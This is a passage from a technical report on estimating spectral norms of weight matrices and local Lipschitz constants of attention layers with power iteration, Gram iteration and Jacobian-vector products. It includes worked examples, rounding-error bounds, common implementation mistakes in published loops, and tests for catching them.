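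Lanczos is more sensitive to rounding errors than power iteration, and it still needs a burn-in. According to *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026), both methods need on the order of $\log n$ steps to get within a constant factor of the norm. Lanczos estimates are also lower bounds on the norm.

### Bounds from above

A certified upper bound requires a different calculation. The simplest is the Frobenius norm, which equals $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\dots}$ and so cannot be less than $\sigma_1$. For $\mathrm{diag}(3,\,2.9)$ it is 4.17, which is 39% above the spectral norm of 3.

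Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, sharpen this bound by squaring the matrix. Starting from $G_0=W$, they compute $G_{j+1}=G_j^\top G_j$, which squares every singular value. After $j$ squarings the bound is

$$\sigma_1\le\lVert G_j\rVert_F^{1/2^j}=\Big(\sum_i\sigma_i^{2^{j+1}}\Big)^{1/2^{j+1}}.$$

The sum always contains the largest singular value, so the result is never too low. As the exponent grows, the largest singular value dominates the sum and the bound approaches $\sigma_1$. The two procedures close in on the norm of $\mathrm{diag}(3,\,2.9)$ from opposite sides:

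| Steps or squarings | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.950 | 4.17 |
| 1 | 2.954 | 3.51 |
| 2 | 2.957 | 3.22 |
| 3 | 2.960 | 3.09 |
| 5 | 2.967 | 3.005 |

Gram iteration gives an upper bound on the spectral norm, and the guarantee on its accuracy does not depend on the gap between singular values. For a matrix of rank $r$, the bound after $j$ squarings is at most $r^{1/2^{j+1}}$ times the true spectral norm. At rank 768, this factor is 27.7 with no squarings (the Frobenius norm), 1.11 after five and 1.003 after ten.

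Each squaring is a full matrix product, though, and takes several hundred times as much computation as a step of power iteration at this size. The matrix entries also grow very quickly. If the norm is 3, they exceed the range of 32-bit arithmetic after seven squarings, so Delattre and colleagues rescale the matrix each time and undo the scaling at the end. The method also needs the explicit matrix, so it can't be used for Jacobians too large to write down.

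Delattre and colleagues compared Gram iteration with power iteration on 100 random matrices of 2,000 by 1,000, whose largest singular values are close together. Gram iteration always reached the limit of machine precision in fewer than 15 iterations. Power iteration needed at least 90 and sometimes 5,000, and its estimate was below the true norm throughout. They also found a case in ResNet18, an image classifier, where using power iteration made an upper bound invalid. An earlier method bounds the norm of a convolutional layer with a formula that contains four matrix norms, which it computes by power iteration. For one layer it gave a bound of 2.03, although a longer run of power iteration on the layer itself had already reached 2.05.

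Errors of this size compound over a network. If every factor in a product of 24 norms is 1% too low, the product is 21% too low.

Some other upper bounds take less computation than one squaring. For example, $\sigma_1$ is at most the square root of the product of the largest row sum and the largest column sum of absolute values. For $\mathrm{diag}(3,\,2.9)$ this bound is exactly 3. For the earlier matrix with rows $(3,0)$ and $(4,5)$ it is 7.94, which is worse than the Frobenius norm of 7.07. Neither bound is always better, so it makes sense to compute both.

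Multiplying $W$ by random vectors can also give an upper bound on the spectral norm $\sigma_1$ that holds with high probability. If $x$ has independent standard normal entries, then $\lVert Wx\rVert$ is at least $\sigma_1$ times the absolute value of a standard normal number, so $\theta\lVert Wx\rVert$ is below $\sigma_1$ with probability at most $0.8/\theta$. With $\theta=8$ and six independent vectors, the largest of the six values is below $\sigma_1$ at most about once in a million trials. Unlike Gram iteration, this method needs only products with the matrix. But if all 768 singular values are equal, $\lVert Wx\rVert$ is about 28 times $\sigma_1$, and the bound is more than 200 times too high. *On the Upper Bounds for the Matrix Spectral Norm* (2025) reduces this excess with an estimator called Counterbalance, which adds a term based on two steps of the power method so that the random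 term can have a smaller multiplier.

### What rounding requires

A strict bound must also cover the rounding errors made in computing it. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) gives a recipe for the Frobenius norm in 64-bit arithmetic. For a matrix with $N$ entries and a computed sum of squares $\hat\sigma$, the bound is

$$\lVert W\rVert_F\le\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma+a}{1-\gamma_N}},\qquad \gamma_N=\frac{Nu}{1-Nu},\qquad u=2^{-53},$$

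with the square root rounded up. The small term $a$ covers products too close to zero for the number format, and the program checks that nothing has overflowed. For a 768-by-768 matrix $\gamma_N$ is about $7\times10^{-11}$, so strictness costs almost nothing. The same formula with the precision of 32-bit arithmetic would raise the bound by almost 2%.

Most processors can also round every operation upwards. *Certification of the QR factor R, and of lattice basis reducedness* explains that upward rounding is enough for a certified upper bound when the calculation involves no subtraction. A sum of squares meets that condition, but the entries of the Gram matrix are sums of positive and negative products, so Gram iteration needs an extra error term at every squaring. With $m$ rows, the computed $G^\top G$ can differ from the true one by up to $\gamma_m\lVert G\rVert_F^2$ in Frobenius norm. Adding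 this amount before taking the root restores the certified upper bound.

### The query-key product

Attention scores depend on the query and key weights only through the query-key matrix $A=K^\top Q/\sqrt k$, so the relevant norm is that of $A$. *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (2026) estimates this norm by power iteration without forming $A$. Each step multiplies a vector $v$ by $Q$ and then $K^\top$, and multiplies the result by $K$ and then $Q^\top$. In a head of width 64 with $d=768$, this takes a sixth of the multiplications needed with the full matrix. The memory saving is greater for large models. In Llama-2-70B, where $d=8192$, the full matrix would have 67 million entries.

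For a bound from above, the same structure shrinks the problem to 64 by 64. QR factorisation writes $K^\top$ as a matrix with orthonormal columns times a small triangular matrix $R_K$, and $Q^\top$ likewise with $R_Q$. Orthonormal columns do not change lengths, so

$$\lVert A\rVert_2=\frac{\lVert R_KR_Q^\top\rVert_2}{\sqrt k}.$$

Gram iteration on a matrix of that size takes almost no time, but a strict bound must also account for rounding error in the factorisation.

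The product of the separate norms is an upper bound on $\lVert K^\top Q\rVert_2$, but it can be a very poor one. Let

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad K=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad K^\top Q=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each factor has norm 4, so multiplying their norms gives an upper bound of 16, but the norm of $K^\top Q$ is only 2. If we replace both entries of 0.5 with zero, the bound is still 16, even though $K^\top Q$ is now zero and the head attends equally to every token.

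This excess has no upper limit, because the separate norms are partly arbitrary. Multiplying a row of $Q$ by 100 and dividing the same row of $K$ by 100 leaves every score unchanged, so the model computes the same function. If $Q$ and $K$ are both the identity, doing this to one row and the reverse to another raises the product of the norms from 1 to 10,000.

The separate norms of $K$ and $Q$ remain useful for models with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on the tokens' positions. Each attention head in these models has a different query-key matrix for every distance between two tokens. Rotations do not change norms, so $\lVert K\rVert_2\lVert Q\rVert_2/\sqrt k$ bounds the norms of all these matrices. A tighter bound requires a separate calculation for each distance.

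### One head at a time

Software usually stacks the query weights of all heads in one matrix and the key weights in another. Multiplying these matrices gives the sum of the heads' query-key products, which can cancel. If one head has $K^\top Q=2I$ and another has $-2I$, the sum is zero, so power iteration on the stacked matrices gives a norm of 0, although the correct value for each head is 2.

The calculation therefore has to split the stored matrices into heads first. Power iteration can then run on all heads in parallel, as long as each head has its own vector $v$ and its own rescaling. With a common rescaling, the vectors of all heads except the one with the largest norm would soon shrink towards zero.

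Combining the value weights $V$ with the head's output matrix $W^{(h)}$ can similarly tighten the bound. Nothing comes between them, so they act as the single matrix $W^{(h)}V$, whose norm is at most the product of the separate norms and often smaller. Summing $W^{(h)}V$ over the heads before taking the norm would again be a mistake. The heads average the tokens with different weights, so terms that cancel in this sum need not cancel in the layer's output.

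### One step per update in training

Some training methods need the norm of every weight matrix at every update. Yoshida and Miyato (2017) add a penalty on spectral norms to the training loss, and Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) divide each matrix by its estimated norm (spectral normalisation). A full run of power iteration at each update would take too much computation, so both use a warm start, taking a single step from the vector kept from the previous update. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) reuses vectors in the same way, because the weights change slowly during training, and recommends several fresh runs when no good starting vector is available.

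A warm start works well as long as the top singular vector stays roughly the same. Suppose the matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(3,2)$ and the stored vector is $(1,\,0.001)$, which is very close to the top singular vector. If training then changes the matrix to $\mathrm{diag}(3,4)$, the true norm rises to 4, but the estimate is still 3.00 after one more step. Even if the matrix does not change again, the estimate is only 3.53 after twelve steps and 3.97 after fifteen. During this time, spectral normalisation divides by too small a number, so the layer's norm starts at 1.33 instead of 1.

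*Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* claims a limit on this error: if the true norm grows by a factor $\rho$ between two steps, the estimate is too low by at most the factor $\rho$, and only until the next update. This is right when all the weights grow together. In the paper's stress test, the weights suddenly became four times as large, and the scale factor derived from the estimate rose from 5.8 to 93.8 in the same forward pass. The limit does not hold for every change, however. If $\mathrm{diag}(3,2)$ becomes $\mathrm{diag}(1,4)$, the norm grows by a factor of 1.33, but the old vector gives an estimate of about 1, which is too low by a factor of 4. The earlier example also shows that one update may not be enough to correct the error.

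Penalizing the largest singular value makes a change of top direction more likely. The penalty lowers that value until it is close to the second, after which any of several directions can become the top one. The estimated norm is still fairly accurate in that case, but the vector may not be. Del Corso proved that no guarantee like the one for the norm exists for the vector: for any number of steps, there are matrices for which the average sine of the angle between the computed vector and the top direction is at least $1-1/n$. The gradient of the penalty depends on this vector, so the penalty may act on one direction and not on another that is equally strong.

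Delattre and colleagues trained ResNet18 with a penalty on every convolutional layer whose norm was above 1. Some layers ended with a norm of 1.1 when they used the earlier method based on power iteration, at ten steps per update, while all layers ended at 1 with Gram iteration. The stored vectors are unnecessary for a trained model, because running power iteration again from several random starts and squaring each matrix ten times take only seconds.

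## Estimating the local Lipschitz constant at an input with Jacobian-vector products

The local Lipschitz constant of an attention layer depends on the input $X$, unlike the spectral norms of the weight matrices. Power iteration also works on the layer's Jacobian $J$, with a JVP replacing multiplication by $W$ and a VJP replacing multiplication by $W^\top$.

### The derivative of one head

Suppose every token $x_j$ moves in a direction $\epsilon_j$, and let a dot mark the resulting rate of change. The score $s_{ij}=x_i^\top A^\top x_j$ is a product of two tokens, so the product rule gives

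$$\dot s_{ij}=x_i^\top A^\top\epsilon_j+x_j^\top A\,\epsilon_i .$$

The weights of a token always sum to 1, so a weight rises only if its score rises by more than the weighted average of that token's scores:

$$\dot P_{ij}=P_{ij}\Big(\dot s_{ij}-\sum_l P_{il}\,\dot s_{il}\Big).$$

The output $V\sum_j P_{ij}x_j$ is again a product, and it changes at the rate $V\sum_j(P_{ij}\epsilon_j+\dot P_{ij}x_j)$. Inserting $\dot P_{ij}$ and collecting terms around the average $m_i=\sum_l P_{il}x_l$ gives the derivative from the first section, now split into three terms, as Castin and colleagues state it in a lemma:

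$$(J\epsilon)_i=\underbrace{V\sum_j P_{ij}\,\epsilon_j}_{\text{values}}+\underbrace{V\sum_j P_{ij}(x_j-m_i)\,x_j^\top A\,\epsilon_i}_{\text{own query}}+\underbrace{V\sum_j P_{ij}(x_j-m_i)\,x_i^\top A^\top\epsilon_j}_{\text{keys}} .$$

The value term is the change in the output with the attention weights held fixed. The query term depends only on the movement of token $i$. When $x_i$ moves, its query changes, which shifts its attention among the tokens even if the others stay still. The sum in this term is the covariance matrix of the tokens under the attention weights of token $i$, multiplied by $A\epsilon_i$. This is the term that grows without limit in the proof by Kim and colleagues. The key term is the effect of the other tokens moving, which makes their keys match the query of token $i$ better or worse than before. Token $i$ also has a key, so the sum includes $j=i$.

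With a causal mask, all three sums stop at $j=i$. BERT also adds a bias $b_Q$ to its queries. This changes only the key term, where $Qx_i+b_Q$ replaces $Qx_i$. A bias on the keys has no effect, because it adds the same amount to every score of a given token.

The smallest useful example has two tokens that are single numbers, 1 and 0, with $A=V=1$. Token 1 has scores 1 and 0, hence weights 0.731 and 0.269. The zero token has two scores of zero and divides its attention equally. In the order of the formula, the three terms are

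$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0.731&0.269\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.197&0\\0&0.25\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.197&-0.197\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.124&0.072\\0.5&0.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second token's query is zero, so changing the keys cannot alter its scores, and the second row of the key matrix is therefore zero. The spectral norm of $J$ is 1.303, but it would be 1.03 with frozen weights.

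### Alternating the two products

For 100 tokens of width 768, the full matrix $J$ would take up 24 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, and for 1,000 tokens it would take up 2.4 terabytes. Even for 100 tokens, computing $J$ would take 76,800 JVPs, one for each column, followed by a singular value decomposition. Fifty rounds of power iteration take 100 products and require storing only a few vectors of 0.3 megabytes each, plus the layer's intermediate values.

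```
u = independent standard normal numbers, in the shape of X
u = u / ‖u‖
repeat T times:
    w  = JVP(f, X, u)        (J u, in the shape of the output)
    z  = VJP(f, X, w)        (Jᵀ J u, in the shape of the input)
    mu = sum of the entries of u * z      (equal to ‖J u‖²)
    u  = z / ‖z‖
return sqrt(mu)
```

All norms here are Frobenius norms. When the iteration starts from $(1,0)$ in the two-token example, the square root of `mu` is 1.230 in the first round, 1.299 in the second and 1.303 in the third.

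The previous section's analysis of random starts also applies here, but with a larger dimension. For an input of 76,800 numbers, the bound that holds for every matrix allows an average error of up to 10% in the squared norm after 99 steps. Most layers converge much sooner, but a run of only a few steps can end before the burn-in period is over.

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Matters*, use a correct version of this loop on the image generator FLUX.1-dev. Their map is the model's velocity field, which gives the direction and speed at which an image moves to or from pure noise. They run three rounds at every second step of the path from image to noise, then use one more JVP to report $\lVert Ju\rVert$, which makes the square root unnecessary. They take the 95th percentile of the results as the model's empirical Lipschitz constant. Three rounds may be enough to compare vague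 text prompts with precise ones, which is their purpose, provided that the errors are similar for both. As an estimate of the largest local constant on the path, however, the figure is biased low, both because the iteration is short and because the percentile drops the highest values. They drop these values to guard against rare numerical spikes, but rerunning the suspicious inputs in higher precision would distinguish spikes from inputs that really are sensitive.

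### The missing square root

In their main text, Castin and colleagues describe the method correctly: power iteration converges to the largest eigenvalue of $J^\top J$, which is $\lVert J\rVert_2^2$. The appendix with the detailed steps computes the same quantity as `mu` above but says that it converges to $\lVert J\rVert_2$. Anyone who programs the appendix as printed gets the square of the local constant. (The appendix also divides by the norm of a vector that the loop has not yet computed, which is clearly a misprint in the index.)

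The slip squares the local constant, so 30 becomes 900. A constant below 1 shrinks, so 0.5 becomes 0.25 and the layer looks less sensitive than it is. The slip probably did not affect the published measurements. On inputs built to make the layer as sensitive as possible, the plotted values grow like $\sqrt n$ with the number of tokens $n$, as the paper's theory predicts for the norm, whereas the square would have grown like $n$.

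### Loops that use only one of the products

A more serious error is to leave out the VJP, feeding the result of each JVP straight into the next:

```
repeat T times:
    w = JVP(f, X, u)
    u = w / ‖w‖
return ‖w‖
```

This multiplies by $J$ over and over instead of by $J^\top J$. If it settles, it settles on an eigenvector, a direction that $J$ maps to a multiple of itself, and returns the absolute value of the largest eigenvalue. That value is never above the spectral norm and can be far below it. Take

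$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&10\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 1, but $J$ maps $(0,1)$ to $(10,1)$, and its spectral norm is 10.10. Starting from $(0,1)$, the two loops give:

| Round | JVP and VJP | JVP only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.05 | 10.05 |
| 2 | 10.10 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 10.10 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 10.10 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 10.10 | 1.01 |

The faulty loop's estimates get worse the longer it runs. A drop in the estimate beyond rounding error is a sign of the fault, because the correct loop's estimates never decrease apart from rounding. When the largest eigenvalues are a complex pair, the faulty loop may not converge. For example, the matrix with rows $(0,-2)$ and $(1,0)$ has norm 2, but starting the faulty loop at $(1,0)$ gives estimates of 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on.

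The two loops agree when $J$ is symmetric, but the Jacobian of an attention layer generally is not, because token $i$ may attend to token $j$ without $j$ attending to $i$. On the two-token example, the JVP-only loop returns 1.204 instead of 1.303. The gap can be much larger in long sequences. In the earlier example of 100 tokens that put nearly all their attention on token 1, the norm is 10 if $V=I$, but the largest eigenvalue is only 1. Whenever the weights stay fixed and $V=I$, the largest eigenvalue is exactly 1 for any attention matrix $P$, because each row of $P$ sums to 1. The JVP-only loop therefore does not capture how sensitivity can grow with sequence length.

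*Temporal Anchoring in Deepening Embedding Spaces* (Alpay, Kilictas and Alakkad, 2025) gives the JVP-only loop for estimating the Lipschitz constants of attention heads. Its code for weight matrices, on the same page, correctly multiplies by both $W$ and $W^\top$. If a head's output is narrower than its input, as it usually is, the JVP-only loop cannot run because `w` no longer has the shape of an input. On a full layer the shapes match, so the loop runs and no error alerts the user to the mistake.

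A mirror image of this error appears in Wu (2026), in *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs*. There the loop repeats the VJP alone, then applies a single JVP and returns the length of the result. Wu says that this converges to the largest singular value. It actually converges to an eigenvector of $J^\top$ and measures how far $J$ stretches it. The result is a valid lower bound and often a fairly good one. On the matrix above it gives 10.05, so that example does not expose the mistake. A third coordinate is enough to do so:

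$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&10&0\\0&0.5&0\\0&0&0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

The spectral norm is 10.02, but both faulty loops return 0.9, the largest eigenvalue. That eigenvalue belongs to the third coordinate, which is unrelated to the large entry.

Alpay and colleagues test whether an attention layer is a contraction, meaning it always brings two inputs closer together, by checking that the estimate is below 1. Wu's condition for a language model to remain safe over a long conversation is also a constant below 1. With this Jacobian, both tests would pass a layer that can enlarge a small change tenfold.

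### Getting both products out of the software

Most libraries now run attention through fused kernels such as FlashAttention, which combine all the steps in one pass over the data. These kernels provide the output and the backward pass, which is usually all that training needs. The backward pass gives the VJP, but the JVP is harder to get because, as *Channel Match* points out, the standard FlashAttention kernel doesn't return forward-mode derivatives.

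When an operation lacks forward mode, the usual substitute is double backward, which takes the VJP of the map $u\mapsto J^\top u$ at any $u$. This requires differentiating the backward pass, and a fused kernel may lack that derivative too. In the forum thread *RuntimeError*, a user trying to compute second derivatives of a GPT model reports that the software stopped because it had no derivative for the backward pass of its flash attention kernel. Double backward therefore helps with other operations that lack forward mode, but not with a standard fused attention kernel.

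Switching to the plain implementation of attention solves both problems. In PyTorch, this means wrapping the attention call in `sdpa_kernel(SDPBackend.MATH)`. The plain version stores $P$, but this hardly matters for passages of ordinary length. Twelve heads with 2,048 tokens have 50 million attention weights, which take up 200 megabytes as 32-bit numbers, and the derivative needs a few more arrays of that size.

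For the very long sequences in video and 3D models, storing these arrays is impractical, and several groups have written fused kernels for the JVP. Their interest is in training fast generators whose loss function contains a JVP, but the same kernels can serve for power iteration. Let $\tilde Q$, $\tilde K$ and $\tilde V$ hold the queries, keys and values of one head, with one token per row, let $S$ hold the scores, and let $O=P\tilde V$ be the output. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) gives the JVP in the compact form

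$$\dot S=\frac{\dot{\tilde Q}\tilde K^\top+\tilde Q\dot{\tilde K}^\top}{\sqrt k},\qquad a_i=\sum_j P_{ij}\dot S_{ij},\qquad \dot O=P\dot{\tilde V}+(P\odot\dot S)\tilde V-a\odot O,$$

where $a\odot O$ multiplies row $i$ of $O$ by $a_i$. This is the lemma again in a different arrangement. The value term is $P\dot{\tilde V}$, the two parts of $\dot S$ carry the query and key terms, and subtracting $a\odot O$ has the same effect as subtracting $m_i$ from each token. Everything in the formula is a sum over $j$, so a kernel can work through the tokens in blocks and discard each block of $P$ after use.

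Lu and Song first worked this out in *Simplifying, Stabilizing and Scaling Continuous-Time Consistency Models* (2024). Their method adds two running totals to those that FlashAttention already keeps for each token, one for $(P\odot\dot S)\tilde V$ and one for $a$. A later version in *Large Scale Diffusion Distillation via Score-Regularized Continuous-Time Consistency* (2025) builds on FlashAttention-2. *Causal-rCM* (2026) extends that kernel to custom masks, which it stores as ranges of permitted query-key pairs instead of a full table. *Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025) adds a backward pass through the JVP itself. This is useful for changing the input or the weights to raise or lower the estimate, but power iteration does not need it.

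### Finite differences

A JVP is a rate of change, so two ordinary evaluations of the layer can approximate it:

$$Ju\approx\frac{f(X+hu)-f(X-hu)}{2h}.$$

Evans and Tanner (2026) run power iteration this way in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* to measure how sensitive a network's output is to its weights. The method is attractive for attention because the finite difference needs only forward passes and the VJP needs only an ordinary backward pass, and every fused kernel provides both.

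The difficulty lies in the choice of $h$. If it is too large, the slope changes between the two points. If it is too small, the outputs agree in nearly all their digits and the subtraction leaves mostly rounding error. The best compromise is roughly the cube root of the rounding unit, measured against the distance over which the slope of $f$ changes noticeably. By this rule of thumb, the number format limits the accuracy as follows:

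| Number format | Rounding unit | Relative step | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.0039 | 0.16 | 2.5% |
| 16-bit float | 0.00049 | 0.08 | 0.6% |
| 32-bit float | $6\times10^{-8}$ | 0.004 | 0.0015% |
| 64-bit float | $1.1\times10^{-16}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-9}$% |

Finite differences are inaccurate in the 16-bit formats that fused kernels mostly use. They are accurate enough in 32-bit arithmetic, but the plain implementation of attention usually offers an exact JVP there. They are therefore useful mainly for code that supports neither forward mode nor double backward. The scores are products of tokens and the softmax exponentiates them, so the slope of an attention layer can change over a distance much smaller than the tokens' norms. It is best to try several step sizes $h$, each a tenth of the one before, and to use a range in which the result stays the same.

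With a larger step $h$, the quotient $\|f(X+hu)-f(X-hu)\|/(2h)$ no longer approximates the local constant. It is still the ratio of output change to input change for two actual inputs, so it is, up to rounding error, a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of $f$ on any set that contains both.

### Precision, dropout and padding

NVIDIA's *Attention*, the documentation for its fused kernels, lists only 16-bit formats for Ampere and Ada chips. Bfloat16 rounding errors of 0.4% per operation are tolerable when a model generates text, but they can push the computed $\lVert Ju\rVert$ above the true norm, so that the estimate is no longer a lower bound. Float16 loses precision on very small numbers. A unit vector with 76,800 entries has entries of about 0.0036, and multiplying one of these by an attention weight of 0.01 gives a number below float16's full-precision range.

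The simplest remedy is to convert the weights and input to 32-bit numbers, or to 64-bit numbers for a small test, before running the estimate. This measures an idealised version of the layer. In 16-bit arithmetic, the layer's output changes in small steps and has no useful derivative, while automatic differentiation in any number format returns the derivative of the underlying smooth formula. Some fused kernels also add numbers in a different order between runs, so the last digits of an estimate may vary. NVIDIA's table has a separate column for kernels that avoid this variation.

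Dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training, must be off. Otherwise the JVP and the VJP each draw a new random pattern, and the loop multiplies by the Jacobian of one function and the transposed Jacobian of another. Switching the model to evaluation mode normally turns dropout off. But attention code often passes the dropout rate as a separate argument, which must then be zero outside training, as it is in the code from the forum thread.

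Padding can make the estimate too high and is easy to overlook. Software adds dummy tokens to shorter texts so that it can process texts of different lengths together. The mask stops real tokens from attending to the dummies, but the dummies usually still attend to the real tokens and produce their own outputs. For 50 identical real tokens, 50 dummies and $V=I$, including these outputs gives an estimate of 1.41 instead of 1. The loop should therefore set `u` to zero at the padded positions before each JVP, and `w` to zero there before each VJP.

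Texts in a batch do not influence one another, so the Jacobian of the batch is block diagonal, with one block per text. If power iteration rescales the whole batch by a single norm, it converges to the largest local constant among the texts. Estimating the constant for each text requires computing a norm and rescaling separately for each one.

Position embeddings and biases need the same care. The safest way to include them is to differentiate the model's own attention module instead of a rewritten formula.

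### More starts and better use of the products

As with weight matrices, the largest result from several random starts is the best one. The starts can run in parallel, since software can pass a block of vectors through the same layer at once. The norm estimate does not require a single dominant singular value, although Luo and colleagues write that power iteration assumes one. If several singular values tie for the largest, `u` settles on some mixture of their directions, and $J$ stretches all such mixtures by the same factor. Ties do occur in attention. For example, when all tokens are identical and $V=I$, moving every token by the same vector gives a ratio of 1 whatever the vector's direction, so 768 directions tie.

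The Lanczos method from the previous section also works with the alternating products. Its sensitivity to rounding is easy to control here by making each new vector orthogonal to all the earlier ones, since storing fifty vectors takes only 15 megabytes. A warm start from the previous input reduces the number of rounds when many inputs are similar, such as a text and the same text with one word changed, but at least one run should also use a random start.

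The running time also depends on whether the program re-evaluates the layer in every round. If it does, fifty rounds take about as much arithmetic as 300 evaluations of the layer, based on the figures in JAX's documentation. Since $X$ never changes during the loop, the program can halve this total by evaluating the layer once and reusing the intermediate values, but it must then keep those values in memory until the loop ends.

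### Tests that catch mistakes

A wrong loop still returns a plausible number, so the code needs tests with known answers. One that works on the real layer at full size is the adjoint identity. For any input direction $v$ and output direction $u$,

$$\langle Jv,\,u\rangle=\langle v,\,J^\top u\rangle ,$$

where the brackets denote the sum of products of matching entries. On the two-token example with $v=(1,0)$ and $u=(0,1)$, the JVP is $(1.124,\,0.5)$ and the VJP is $(0.5,\,0.75)$, so both sides equal 0.5. In practice $v$ and $u$ are random. The difference between the two sides should be below about $10^{-5}$ of $\lVert Jv\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert$ in 32-bit arithmetic, and many orders of magnitude smaller in 64-bit.

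The identity fails if dropout is on or if the two products use different masks. It cannot detect an error that the JVP and the VJP share. For example, if the code treats the attention weights as constants, both products omit the query and key terms and still satisfy the identity. The identity also does not test the power iteration loop that calls the two products.

A direct measurement covers both gaps. After the loop finishes, the program moves the input a short distance $h$ along the final `u`, runs the layer and divides the size of the output change by $h$. In the two-token example with $h=0.01$, this gives 1.305, close to the estimate of 1.303. If the loop omits the square root, it reports 1.698, which doesn't match the measurement. Frozen attention weights also cause a mismatch, unless the query and key terms happen to be negligible in that direction. A single-product loop can still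 pass, because it may correctly report how far $J$ stretches its own direction without having found the direction that $J$ stretches most.

The best way to check for that is with a small case where the Jacobian is explicit. With 4 tokens of width 8, $J$ has only 32 rows and columns. JVPs along the 32 coordinate directions give its columns, VJPs give its rows, and the two versions should match. A standard routine then computes the largest singular value for comparison with the loop's result. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* also gives a closed-form matrix expression for the Jacobian of a single head, which allows a comparison without automatic differentiation. The weights in this test should be random and not symmetric, or the faulty loops may pass.

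At full size, a rougher check is to estimate the Frobenius norm of $J$ from random vectors. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) explains that if $v$ has independent standard normal entries, the average of $\lVert Jv\rVert^2$ is $\lVert J\rVert_F^2$. The error of the estimate shrinks as the number of random vectors grows. As with weight matrices, the spectral norm lies between $\lVert J\rVert_F/\sqrt r$ and $\lVert J\rVert_F$, where $r$ is the rank of $J$. For the matrix with rows $(1,10)$ and $(0,1)$, this range is 7.14 to 10.10, which rules out the value 1 from the JVP-only loop. For a large layer the range is wide, since $\sqrt r$ can reach 277 with 100 tokens of width 768. A few random vectors may also underestimate $\lVert J\rVert_F$, so this is not a certified bound even at the one input.

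When all tokens are identical, the norm of $J$ is known exactly at any size. If every token equals the same vector $x$, then $m_i=x$, the differences $x_j-m_i$ are zero, and the query and key terms vanish. Without a mask, the norm is then exactly $\lVert V\rVert_2$. For $V=I$ it is 1, as in the earlier example with 100 identical tokens, which Castin and colleagues also note. A different result points to a mistake in the set-up, such as padding that is included in the attention or a causal mask that should be off. With a causal mask and $V=I$, the norm is 1.14 for two tokens and rises towards 2 as the sequence gets longer.

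With $V=I$ this test says nothing about the loop. The Jacobian is symmetric and its norm is 1, so a missing square root changes nothing and both single-product loops give the right answer. Replacing the identity with the matrix $W$ from the start of the report, with rows $(3,0)$ and $(4,5)$, is enough to tell them apart:

| Loop | Tokens 1 and 0 | $J$ with rows $(1,10)$, $(0,1)$ | Identical tokens, $V=I$ | Identical tokens, $V=W$ |
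|---|---|---|---|---|
| JVP and VJP, with square root | 1.303 | 10.10 | 1 | 6.71 |
| Square root missing | 1.698 | 101.99 | 1 | 45 |
| JVP only | 1.204 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| VJP only, then one JVP | 1.278 | 10.05 | 1 | 6.40 |

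## Going from one input to many

Power iteration gives the sensitivity of an attention layer at one input, but a claim about the layer has to cover a set of inputs. The usual approach is to run it at many inputs and summarise the results. Apart from rounding, each result is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of any open region containing that input. For a region containing all the inputs, the mean, any percentile and the maximum of the results are therefore also lower bounds, and the maximum is the closest.

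### Maxima and percentiles

An earlier example had three tokens that were single numbers. Suppose two of them stay at 10 and −10, and the first, $x$, can lie anywhere between. With $a=1$ and a value weight of 1, the derivative of the first token's output with respect to $x$ is:

| $x$ | Derivative |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 42 |
| 0.2 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.009 |
| 5 | $10^{-11}$ |

If $x$ is uniformly distributed between −10 and 10, the 95th percentile of this derivative is 0.75. This is below the average of 1 because nearly all the change in the output happens in a narrow band around zero. A percentile describes the inputs that occur often, but an attacker would choose an input in that band.

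Zhan and colleagues compute the 95th percentile they report for their image generator from only 13 values for each path from image to noise. If twelve of those values were 5 and one were 10, the 95th percentile would be 7 with the usual interpolation between ranks. Their bound on the error in reconstructing an image contains the factor $(e^L-1)/L$, where $L$ is the largest local constant over a region around the path. Using 7 instead of 10 would make that factor 14 times too small, so the percentile cannot replace $L$ in the bound.

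The maximum tends to rise with the number of inputs, so a maximum over 10,000 texts is not comparable with one over 100. For independent inputs from one source, the chance that all $N$ results fall below the source's 95th percentile is $0.95^N$, which drops below 5% at $N=59$. Reaching the same 5% level for the 99th percentile takes 299 inputs. These figures apply only to further inputs from the same source, not to adversarially chosen ones.

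### Measurements on text

Castin and colleagues measured how the local constant changes with text length. They cut passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and from AG News, a collection of news articles, into non-overlapping extracts. They made ten extracts for every even length from 2 to 100 tokens, or 500 per batch. They then ran each extract through a model and estimated the local constant of one full attention layer.

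The models were a pretrained BERT, the same BERT with a causal mask, and GPT-2, both pretrained and freshly initialised. In the main results, which leave out the pretrained GPT-2, the local Lipschitz constant grew roughly as the fourth root of the sequence length for every text used, with or without a mask. It therefore increased by a factor of about 2.7 from 2 to 100 tokens. Square-root growth, the fastest the theory allows at a fixed token radius, would have given a factor of 7.1.

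Pretrained GPT-2 did not follow the pattern, as its local constant could grow faster than the square root of the length. Castin and colleagues trace this to the model's learned position embeddings, which make token size depend on text length even after normalisation. This is consistent with the theory, whose bound also rises with the token radius. However, a growth rate measured on one model may not hold for another, and a plot against length should also show token size, as theirs does.

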